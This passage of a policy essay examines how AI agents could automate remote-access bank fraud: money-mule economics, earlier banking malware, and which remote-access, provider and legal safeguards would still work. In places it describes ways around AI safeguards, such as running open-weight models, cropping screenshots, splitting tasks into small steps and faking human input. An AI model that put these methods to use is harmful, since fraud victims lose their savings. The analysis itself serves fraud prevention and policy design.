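An agent can be worth using even if it succeeds less often than a person, because the cost of each theft is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. The following figures are invented to show how this works.

If an AI agent's attempts cost a fifth as much as a human operator's, the agent can succeed a fifth as often and still match the human's cost per theft. For example, if a human attempt costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time, each theft costs $5 ÷ 0.02, or $250. An agent whose attempts cost $1 reaches the same $250 with a success rate of 0.4%.

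This comparison counts the cost of each attempt but no other consequences of failure. At a 2% success rate, the group fails 49 times for each theft, compared with 249 times at 0.4%. Every failure is another chance for someone to report a phone number or for a bank to notice a pattern, so an agent would probably need a success rate somewhat above 0.4% to break even.

It also assumes that the group can collect whatever it steals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the group can spend $1,000 a week on attempts but can move the money from only 10 thefts a week.

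| Operator | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Attempts a week | Accounts it could empty | Thefts it can complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $5 | 2% | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent | $1 | 0.4% | 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent | $1 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent | $1 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Agent | $0.50 | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 10 |

Raising the agent's success rate from 0.4% to 1% increases the group's thefts from four to ten. After that, a better or cheaper agent would not add any more thefts. The group could save money by making fewer attempts, but the number of victims would stay the same.

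A large call centre that already steals as much money as it can move would therefore save only wages by switching to agents. A small group with good ways to move money but too few callers could steal much more. If the limit is on the number of thefts rather than the total sum, a group at that limit might still take more by gaining access to more accounts and choosing the richest. For example, a group with access to 20 accounts but able to carry out only 10 thefts could pick the 10 richest.

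### Moving the stolen money

Florêncio and Herley (2010) argued in *Phishing and Money Mules* that this limit is the main constraint on online bank fraud. A money mule receives stolen money and passes it on, sometimes without knowing where it came from. Banks can usually trace and reverse a transfer between two domestic accounts, so the mule forwards the money in a way they can't reverse, such as a wire to a foreign account.

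In the paper's example, a criminal sends $100 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 and forwards $90 to the criminal. When the victim reports the theft, the bank restores the $100 and takes it back from the mule. The criminal still has $90, and the mule has lost $90. If the mule can't pay, the bank may bear the loss. By this reasoning, a criminal with access to 1,000 bank accounts can make little use of them without enough mules.

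Florêncio and Herley supported the argument by looking at which companies phishers targeted. Four of the largest American investment firms, each managing hundreds of billions of dollars or more, together attracted under 1% of phishing attacks in 2007. PayPal handled $12 billion in transactions that year and was the target of 40% of phishing sites. Customers of Fidelity, one of the four firms, logged in with only a username and password, while PayPal offered stronger protection. Phishers most likely preferred PayPal because it was built for paying strangers.

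The price of stolen passwords is less convincing evidence. Passwords sold for around 5% of the money in the account, which fits a shortage of mules, but the same two researchers had earlier attributed low prices to the many sellers who cheated their buyers. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) again argued that the hard part is emptying accounts irreversibly.

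At least one major criminal group seems to have treated money mules as scarce. According to US government allegations reported by Krebs on Security (2019), the leader of a gang known as Evil Corp spent a decade mainly recruiting and managing them.

The argument assumes that American consumers get their money back, which does not always hold in tech-support fraud. Citi refused to reimburse Welles for his wire, so he bore the loss that the paper assigns to the mule. But the criminals still needed somewhere to send the money, and it went through an account at Wells Fargo. They also need an account when victims make the payment themselves. *Following the Fraud*, a study by the British think tank RUSI based on data from Lloyds Bank, notes that such payments often go to an account in a mule's name that the fraudster controls.

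Two changes since 2010 have probably loosened the limit. Cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse, and complaints that mention cryptocurrency now account for most reported American losses to tech-support fraud. Criminals can also buy ready-made accounts. VPNCentral's *Telegram channels are turning verified bank and fintech accounts into money mule marketplaces* describes sellers who supply accounts that have already passed identity checks and offer to replace any that a bank freezes.

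These accounts cost money. VPNCentral's *Cybercriminals exploit French fintech accounts to move stolen money before detection* reports prices of $300 to $700 for verified accounts at European services for freelancers. If each theft uses up one account bought for $500, and labour costs the invented $250, a theft costs $750 in all. An agent that costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 2% of the time reduces the labour cost to $50 and the total to $550, a saving of about 27%. Even if labour were free, each theft would still cost $500.

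However, $500 is little compared with the average reported tech-support loss of about $44,700. If usable accounts were the bottleneck, criminals should be willing to pay far more for them. Banks may freeze each account after a few modest transfers, or accounts may no longer be so scarce. It is hard to say how much theft could increase if operators were cheaper without knowing how much money passes through a typical bought account.

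### Automated theft before language models

Criminals automated operating bank accounts long before they had AI agents, which is a good reason not to treat agents as wholly new. In 2012, the security companies McAfee and Guardian Analytics described a set of thefts they called Operation High Roller. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The latest in cybercrime?*, about a dozen gangs had tried to transfer at least $78 million from accounts at 60 or more financial institutions.

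The victim logged in to the bank on an infected computer and saw a message asking them to wait. Meanwhile, the malware used their password and security code to send a transfer. It usually took 3% or less of the balance to avoid the bank's alerts, but a human operator could step in to take more from an unusually rich account. The $78 million is the amount the gangs tried to steal, and it isn't clear how much they got.

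Automation also extended to the mules' accounts, but people still had to handle the cash. McAfee's *Operation High Roller Raises Financial Fraud Stakes* mentions automated databases of mule accounts. ENISA's *Les braquages de banques en ligne High Roller révèlent des failles* (2012), a statement from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes mules abroad who withdrew the money in cash and sent it on through services such as Western Union.

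The technique later moved to phones. Ivan Pisarev, an analyst at the security company Group-IB, examined Gustuff, a malicious Android program that criminals could rent for $800 a month in 2018. Gustuff used accessibility permissions to fill in payment forms inside real banking apps. ThreatFabric's *The Rage of Android Banking Trojans* (2021) describes how Gustuff could log in, read the balance and pay a money mule without anyone touching the phone. One group of infected phones produced 757 stolen credentials and automated fraud attempts in a week.

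Criminals still use such programs widely. Zimperium's *Mobile Banking Heist* (2026) counted 34 families of banking malware active in 2025. Of these, 85% could take over accounts and transactions, 73% could control the whole device remotely, and half had functions for extortion. The figures don't show how often criminals use these capabilities, and Zimperium sells protection for banking apps. IBM's *Striking gold* describes one current example, GoldDigger, which enters text and presses buttons in the bank's app to send money to the criminal. The method IBM describes doesn't involve a language model.

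### When the screen changes

The usual reply is that these programs follow scripts, which fail when the screen isn't what the script's author expected. ESET's *PromptSpy ushers in era Android threats using GenAI* says PromptSpy consulted Gemini for this reason.

ThreatFabric's *The Rise of RatOn* (2025) shows how narrow a script can be. RatOn makes automatic transfers in the app of a single Czech bank. It finds buttons by their Czech labels, such as those for "new payment" and "send", and sometimes taps a fixed position on the screen. If the bank renamed or moved a few buttons, somebody would have to rewrite the script. RatOn can also lock the phone and display a ransom note on command, so lockout doesn't require a language model either.

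One gang seems to have replaced automation with human operators. *ToxicPanda* (2024), by the Italian fraud-prevention company Cleafy, describes malware that shared many commands with an older program but no longer had the older program's automatic transfer routine. Human operators instead controlled more than 1,500 infected phones, mostly in Italy and Portugal. Cleafy says that working by hand lets the gang use less skilled programmers, steal from customers of any bank, and get past some checks for unusual behaviour.

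An agent could offer the first two advantages without the wages, because it can read an unfamiliar screen. The third is doubtful, because nobody has shown that an agent's typing and clicks would pass for a person's. Cleafy thinks ToxicPanda's developers may have dropped the routine partly because they were inexperienced with European banks and their stricter rules, which makes the case weaker evidence for flexibility.

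Scripts will probably remain the better choice for a popular banking app that rarely changes, because they are cheap and do the same thing every time. An agent is more useful for unfamiliar banks, unexpected pop-ups, and household computers that no script was written to handle. A criminal could use both, much as the High Roller gangs kept a person available for the richest accounts.

### Speed, hours, traces and arrests

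An AI agent's advantage is that one criminal can run many copies at once, whereas a human caller can talk to only one victim at a time. The agent is not especially fast at a single theft. The voice agent in the 2024 experiment took roughly seven seconds per action in its bank transfer. A script written for the app can make the same transfer faster, and a practised person may well be as fast as the agent.

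Much of that advantage disappears if the money has to leave through the same few mules. Florêncio and Herley point out that moving too much money too quickly through one account makes the account's purpose obvious to the bank. A group that emptied 50 accounts in an hour might lose its mules the same day.

Agents can also work at any hour, which matters most when the criminal has unattended access and the device holder is asleep. It matters less when the theft needs the victim's help. The victim must be awake to read out a code or approve a prompt, and the High Roller malware had to wait for its victims to log in. Some phone malware intercepts the codes itself, so the victim doesn't have to read them out.

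The evidence left behind depends on how the criminal controls the device. Malware leaves a program on the device that investigators can take apart, as IBM did with GoldDigger. A criminal's AI agent working through remote-access software leaves little on the device to distinguish it from a person, but it may leave far more elsewhere. Guardio found that Comet continually sent screenshots and accounts of its reasoning to Perplexity's servers. If a criminal used a similar hosted agent, the company running it could have a picture of each screen and a stated reason for each click, a record that no human scammer leaves. Whether police could obtain that record would depend on how long the company kept it.

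Those stored screenshots are a risk to honest users too. Guardio reported that anyone with the full link to one of Comet's screenshots could open it without logging in, even if it showed an inbox or a bank balance.

Police can't arrest an AI agent, only the person who set it to work. Someone running agents from a flat would be much harder to find than a call centre, which has premises, a payroll and dozens of staff who might talk. Researchers would also have fewer witnesses to learn from, since much of what they know about scam compounds comes from people who worked in them.

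If AI agents replaced the callers, police could still find the money mules. Security Affairs' *Online job offers, the reshipping and money mule scams* reports that Italian police identified 879 mules in an operation that Europol coordinated across 28 countries. Catching mules is a poor substitute for catching the organisers, because many mules believe they have taken an ordinary job. WeLiveSecurity's *No Mules Fool* (2009) warned that police were more likely to turn up at a mule's door than at the recruiter's. With the callers gone, mules would make up an even larger share of the people police can find.

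## Which safeguards carry over to AI agents?

Safeguards built into remote-access software carry over best, because they act on the connection whether a person or a program is clicking. Safeguards built into the agent are weaker against crime, because most protect the agent's user and a criminal can avoid them by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter.

The table shows, for each safeguard, who enforces it, whom it protects, and whether it still works if the criminal runs an open-weight model. The criminal's agent is assumed to connect to the victim's device through ordinary remote-access software.

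| Safeguard | Who enforces it | Whom it protects | Survives an open-weight model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on the controlled device | Remote-access vendor | Device holder | Yes | Works unchanged |
| Separate, expiring permission for unattended access | Remote-access vendor or IT department | Device holder | Yes | Works unchanged |
| Verified customers | Remote-access vendor | Device holder, indirectly | Yes | Works unchanged |
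| Visible sign of control and local stop button | Remote-access vendor | Device holder | Yes | Needs adapting |
| Limit on devices per account | Remote-access vendor or IT department | Device holders as a group | Yes | Needs adapting |
| Logs that name the controller | Remote-access vendor or IT department | Device holder, afterwards | Partly | Needs adapting |
| Session risk scoring | Remote-access vendor | Device holder | Partly | Needs adapting |
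| Revocable signatures | Certificate authority and operating system | Device holder, against altered software | Yes, but only for that purpose | Fails as a check on the controller |
| Confirmation before a risky step | Agent's developer | Agent's user | No | Fails if the user is the criminal |
| Usage policy, misuse detection and account bans | AI provider | Anyone the user might harm | No | Works only on models the provider runs |

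### Approval, expiry and verified accounts

Quick Assist shows its approval dialog before the helper can see or control anything, so an agent acting as the helper can't click it, and someone at the computer has to agree. An agent in Alex's place would still have had to persuade David Welles to let it in, though the lie that worked for Alex might have worked for the agent too.

Permission prompts offer less protection once a remote session has started, because the controller can use the mouse to answer many of them. Vendors can prevent this by making their software ignore remote clicks on any prompt that would give the controller more power. Unattended access needs a separate prompt that also ignores remote clicks, so that a user who agrees to one repair does not also agree to every later connection.

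An expiry date on remote-access permission limits how long a mistake lasts. If permission lapses after 30 days, a scammer who set it up on 1 March can't reconnect on 1 April unless somebody renews it. But if renewal takes only a click, an AI agent could connect before the permission expires and renew it, on hundreds of laptops without forgetting one. Renewal should require something the remote session can't supply, such as a PIN typed on the laptop's own keyboard. A data centre has nobody to type a PIN, so a company would need to renew its permissions centrally.

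Customer verification applies to the account, so it makes no difference which model the criminal uses. As a strict example, Microsoft designed Remote Help to work only between accounts in the same organisation, which keeps out a caller who has no account there. The daughter and her father don't belong to the same organisation, so a vendor serving households would have to check her identity another way.

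Criminals can buy verified accounts, but the price adds proportionally more to the cost of an agent's attempt than a human's. Suppose, for illustration, that a human attempt costs $5 and an agent's costs $1. If a verified account costs $500 and the vendor bans it after 100 attempts, each attempt costs $5 more. The human attempt then costs $10 and the agent's $6, so the agent's cost rises from a fifth of the human's to more than half. Any fixed charge per account has this effect, provided the vendor finds and closes bad accounts quickly.

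### Stop buttons, limits, logs and risk scores

A local stop button lets the device holder end a session immediately. A human scammer who loses the connection has to decide whether the victim is worth another try, but a program can retry every few seconds for days. Stopping a session should therefore also cancel any standing permission and block new connections until the device holder allows them again. The sign that someone is controlling the device must stay visible even when the controller blanks the screen. Nobody is looking at the laptop at night, so the owner also needs a message on another device.

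Anthropic already applies this principle to machines that could injure someone. Its *Usage Policy* requires that a qualified person be able to watch equipment such as a vehicle or a press and "stop it at any time", and that the equipment stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. These rules don't cover laptops. They also don't require the person with the stop control to be the one at risk, but on a laptop the device holder would need to have that control.

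CISA and its partners suggested a limit of ten devices an hour, but AI agents need a different limit. At nine devices an hour, a person would reach 72 in an eight-hour shift, while an agent working around the clock would reach 216 a day without triggering the rule. A criminal who opened the account himself could also pass the rule's extra login check, since he holds the second factor. Vendors would need to count devices over days as well as hours, and across accounts that share a payment card or network address. A contractor who looks after 5,000 laptops would exceed almost any limit low enough to constrain a thief, so vendors have good reason to give higher limits to businesses they have verified.

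Logs need to name the account, the agent and the person who gave it the task. If a contractor's agent deletes a folder and the log lists only "technician 4", the client can't tell whether the technician or the agent did it. A criminal can leave the agent's name blank or invent one, so only the vendor's own records of the account, time and network address would be reliable in a fraud case. Quick Assist would need a larger change, because it keeps no log on either computer.

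Risk scoring is based on both the account and behaviour. Microsoft says its Digital Fingerprinting system ties malicious behaviour "back to specific individuals". The company also suspended accounts linked to the ransomware group Storm-1811 and others. An account's bad history is as useful against an agent as against a person.

Behaviour is a harder signal to carry over, because legitimate agents operate a computer in the same way as criminal ones. Microsoft saw no AI in Storm-1811's attacks, in which people telephoned the victims. A system could learn to tell such people from an agent that takes a screenshot, waits several seconds and clicks the exact centre of a button. But as more people use agents for repairs, machine-like input will become a less reliable sign of fraud, and a criminal can add pauses and small errors to make an agent look human. A new account that suddenly connects to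 twenty unrelated households would still be suspicious, even if its pointer moved like a person's.

### What a signature can't show

If an agent controls a genuine copy of a remote-access product, its code signature is valid and nobody has a reason to revoke it. Revoking it would block the vendor's honest customers as well as the criminal.

Code signatures could help more against an agent that a criminal plants on the victim's device. That agent needs a program to send its clicks, and if many criminals used the same signed program, a certificate authority could revoke its certificate. But the model is a file of numbers that the program reads, and Windows's check on the program doesn't show what that file will make it do. A criminal could run an altered model with a legitimate program, and the signature check would find nothing wrong.

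### What the providers forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all prohibit the conduct involved in a remote takeover, some more precisely than others. In September 2025, Anthropic added a section on breaking into computers and networks to its usage policy. The *Usage Policy Update* (2025) attributes the change to agents' growing abilities and lists scaled abuse, malware and cyberattacks as the risks.

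Anthropic now prohibits gaining unauthorised access to "systems, networks, applications, or devices through technical attacks or social engineering". Social engineering means manipulating people, so this covers a caller who talks a victim into approving a remote session. Separate clauses prohibit scams and extortion, which would include most cases where a caller locks victims out of their computers and demands payment.

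Another clause prohibits hidden remote-access tools, but only those that work "below normal system security levels", for example by changing a device's firmware, the built-in software that starts it. It therefore doesn't cover an ordinary RMM program. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* is closer to the actual fraud. Its examples of forbidden uses include installing "backdoors, or monitoring software without authorization" and using another person's stored credentials to get into their account without permission. An agent in Alex's place could have done the second, because Welles kept his passwords on his hard drive.

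In several places Anthropic asks for the authorisation of the "system owner". The rent-to-own stores in the DesignerWare case could have claimed to meet that test, because they owned the computers they used to spy on customers. Anthropic's surveillance rules cover this case better, since they prohibit tracking a person's online activities without that person's consent. A provider that required only the owner's authorisation would not protect the renters, as the FTC was trying to do.

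OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" and, separately, "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also prohibit automating high-stakes financial actions without human review. This requirement protects an honest user from an agent's mistake, but a thief using an agent can satisfy it by approving the transfer himself.

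OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a section on Dots, which states, "You must have permission to use any account or payment method you provide." The section doesn't mention other people's devices, so the general ban on breaching someone else's system has to cover them. The user must also set limits, give clear instructions and review what the agent does. These duties are sensible for the daughter, but the father's protection depends on her diligence, since he has no agreement with OpenAI about her agent.

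Google's main policy, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), predates its current agents. It prohibits generating or distributing content that "facilitates illegal activities or violations of law". A phishing email is clearly content, but it is less clear that a click on a bank's transfer button is. In a post about the policy, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google also mentions a ban on compromising security "by facilitating phishing or malware". The position is clearer for cloud customers because Google applies its Cloud Acceptable Use Policy to AI agents, stating that "this AUP applies to such use".

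### What the providers can detect

A provider that runs the model has a major advantage over a remote-access vendor because it receives the screenshots and instructions. If its model had been operating Welles's laptop, the provider would have received screenshots of the bank's page and a request to send $85,000 to a new recipient. It could have compared that session with the user's other sessions and noticed a different customer's name in each.

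The providers look for misuse. Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations and may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Anthropic also blocks some outputs as the model produces them. Google's support page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes "a combination of automated systems and human review". OpenAI can also withdraw access, and users can appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

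Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to romance scammers, among others. Some account holders had posed as a dating agency, law firms or American officials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. An earlier network had approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their posts about golf.

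These cases show that OpenAI can catch people who use its chatbot for fraud. They involved messages and false identities, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would catch an agent controlling a victim's computer. As with Quick Assist's blocked connections, a count of bans would not show how many scammers the company missed.

A banned user can try again with a stolen account, another provider, or an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Anthropic prohibits reselling access without permission and using another account to get around a ban, but someone committing fraud has little reason to obey either rule. Still, switching may take time and leave him with a less capable agent. In the dental clinic case, the man relied on Gemini to repair his own server, and losing access to Gemini might have hurt him considerably.

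Better detection also requires inspecting honest people's screens more closely. When the daughter's agent repairs her father's laptop, its screenshots may include his email or a letter from his doctor, even though he never accepted the provider's terms. A provider could reduce this intrusion by checking screenshots automatically, keeping only those that raise an alarm, and deleting the rest soon after. But deleting screenshots quickly leaves the provider with less evidence to give the police when a victim discovers a theft a month later.

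Anthropic also verifies some customers through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for access with adjusted safeguards. A provider could similarly let agents control only the user's own machines by default, and ask IT firms to apply for permission to control other people's. A criminal might pass the check with a bought identity, but he would lose more each time the provider banned him.

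### Whose device is on the screen?

A screenshot contains clues to whose device it shows. A remote session may appear as a desktop inside a window, with the remote-access product's toolbar along the top. The name on the account or inbox may differ from the user's. A model could combine these clues and stop to ask.

A criminal can easily remove the clues by making the session fill the screen or having the harness crop each screenshot before it reaches the model. He can also give the model one small step at a time, which made Claude 4.5 Sonnet far more likely to do harm in the OS-Blind tests. The clues also often have an innocent explanation. The daughter's agent couldn't fix her father's printer if it refused to work on any machine with someone else's name on it.

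So the agent needs evidence of permission beyond the user's word. The man who controlled the dental clinic's computers told his agent that it was an authorised security tester. A click on the controlled device is better evidence, unless the controller can already operate the mouse. A code sent to the owner's phone is stronger still, but the phone may also be compromised, as Alex had software on Welles's iPhone as well as his laptop.

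Companies are in a better position because their IT departments already keep lists of the devices they manage. An agent working for a contractor could check the client's management system, which the agent's user doesn't control, to see whether a laptop is listed, whether the contractor may work on it, and until when. This check would also work when the employee who uses the laptop is asleep, because the company has the right to consent on its own behalf.

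In a household, the laptop itself could issue a signed permit allowing the daughter's agent to install updates until midnight, after the father enters a PIN that the remote session can't see. The remote-access program would check the permit before accepting the connection. The program could also run the agent in a separate account, away from the father's browser and its signed-in bank page.

The permit check works against a criminal only if the remote-access program makes it. He can remove a check inside the agent by replacing the model or editing the harness. If the laptop refuses any connection without a valid permit, it doesn't matter which model he uses.

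Even a perfect permit proves only that somebody granted permission, not that the person requesting it was telling the truth. Welles believed he was dealing with Microsoft and would probably have typed in a PIN if Alex had asked. The permit could still have limited what Alex could do if it had covered only email repairs and blocked access to the bank.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

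Amazon has been the most prominent company to demand that agents identify themselves. In September 2026 it blocked Meta's Muse from its shop. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because these are kept in secure storage where the agent can use them without seeing them.

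An Amazon spokesperson argued that applications that buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a seller's decision not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. An agent could put its name in each request it sends to a website, or sign the request with a key so that nobody else could easily use the name. Similarly, a remote-access product could show the father "Anna's AI agent" instead of only "Anna".

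Labelling AI agents would help identify honest ones, which would improve logs and let the father see what he had agreed to. It would do little to expose a criminal, who would leave the label off. The remote-access software would then have to detect whether the clicks came from a person, and the click messages don't contain that information.

A shop that can recognise every agent can also block those that threaten its sales as easily as those that threaten its customers' security. According to Constantin, Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised pages where it recommends products. The two companies disagree about the power to block agents at least as much as they disagree about safety.

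Privacy is a further objection. A label shared by all users of a product reveals only that the visitor uses an agent, but a label unique to each user would let websites follow that person across sites. Even the shared label could be sensitive for someone who relies on an agent because a disability makes a mouse hard to use.

Much of the burden of a strict labeling rule would fall on honest IT firms. They already run scripts on thousands of machines, and they might have to register each script and explain whether it counts as an agent. They might also have to pay for certificates, as some ScreenConnect customers did. A large firm could easily afford this, but a technician who looks after six local shops might give up. A reasonable compromise would require a label only when an agent controls a device that the agent's user doesn't own, and would show the label only to the device holder and the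 remote-access vendor.

Anthropic already requires any consumer chatbot or agent that communicates directly with outside users to tell them, at the start of a session or in the product itself, that they are dealing with AI. An agent that calls the father would have to disclose this, but the rule might not cover one that silently moves his pointer, because that may not count as communicating with him.

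### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on whose permission an agent needs is Amazon's suit against Perplexity. Amazon sued because the Assistant, an agent built into Perplexity's Comet browser, entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their request but without Amazon's permission. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California barred the Assistant from Amazon's shopping site, finding that the customers' permission was probably not enough without Amazon's.

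On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. Without deciding whether the customers' permission was sufficient, the three judges held that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, because the customers had. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes this as a question that courts had not previously decided.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit judges read "whoever" as referring to a person, and described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They then followed *Van Buren* in treating access as entry.

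The judges looked at the route the data took to decide who had entered Amazon's servers. Comet runs on the customer's computer, where the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The customer's computer then contacts Amazon. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a traditional browser, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between the comparisons and held only that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions was not, by itself, entry to Amazon's servers.

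The judges distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook's platform. They also worried that if using an agent without a website's approval were unlawful access, ordinary shoppers might be committing a crime, which gave them a further reason to read the Act narrowly.

The ruling concerns only the federal Act and a similar California law, and only whether Amazon was likely to win, since the case has not gone to trial. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result could change if an AI company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. That exception could be large, because Muse and Dots work mostly in the cloud and their requests needn't pass through the customer's machine as Comet's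 did.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court, which Constantin reported on 21 September. The new complaint relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the judges' main reason for lifting the order would no longer hold.

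Contract law may be a better route for Amazon because the judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms bind its customers, and Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where McCarthy wrote, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. In his view, if every website can forbid agents by contract, people may break rules they have never read, but if none can, a website that has clearly refused an agent has no legal support.

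Under the ruling, if the agent is only a tool, the criminal who directs it is the person accessing the victim's laptop, and he can't blame the software. A prosecutor can use existing computer-crime and fraud statutes without a special law on AI. The provider would often be in Perplexity's position, receiving screenshots from the criminal's computer and returning instructions to it, so a victim would find it hard to hold the provider responsible under the Act. If the agent connected to the victim's laptop from a cloud computer that the provider ran, the victim would have a better argument, but still a difficult one, because the victim would also have to show that the provider accessed the laptop intentionally.

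### Accidents and deliberate misuse

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether an AI company could be liable in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), a question that matters most when nobody intended harm.

Suppose an IT contractor keeps saved connections to 40 clients' computers and tells an agent to delete old user accounts at a dental practice. The agent picks the wrong connection and deletes accounts at a law firm. The contractor didn't intend to enter the law firm's computers for this job, so a prosecution for intrusion would probably fail. The law firm would have to seek compensation from the contractor for breach of contract or carelessness, and perhaps from the AI company if the agent was defective.

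In its terms for customers, OpenAI says of Dots and similar features, "You are responsible for actions they take." That largely settles who is responsible as between OpenAI and the contractor. But the law firm never accepted those terms and isn't bound by them, so a court could still find OpenAI liable to the firm.

When someone deliberately misuses an agent, the agent works as its user intends. If an agent had emptied Welles's account on Alex's instructions, there would have been no malfunction to compensate him for. A law that made developers pay for their models' unintended acts would therefore help the law firm but not Welles. To help him, a law would have to hold the provider liable for a customer's crime and define how much screening is enough. It would be much fairer to hold a provider liable if it kept serving an account after several victims had reported it than if a new customer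 had deceived it. The developer of an open-weight model can't see who is using it or close an account, so the same duty would either have no effect or give the developer a reason not to release the model.

To sue, victims also need money for lawyers and a loss they can claim. Rijo notes that a plaintiff under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. If an agent copied a family's photographs, the family might struggle to show that much loss, although the intrusion would still be a crime.

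When a fake shop tricks the victim's own agent into making a payment, the payment is both a mistake by the agent and a crime by whoever built the page. OpenAI makes users responsible for transactions made on their behalf and tells them to report errors promptly to their bank or payment provider. The bank may reply that its customer gave the agent the card, much as Citi replied to Welles.
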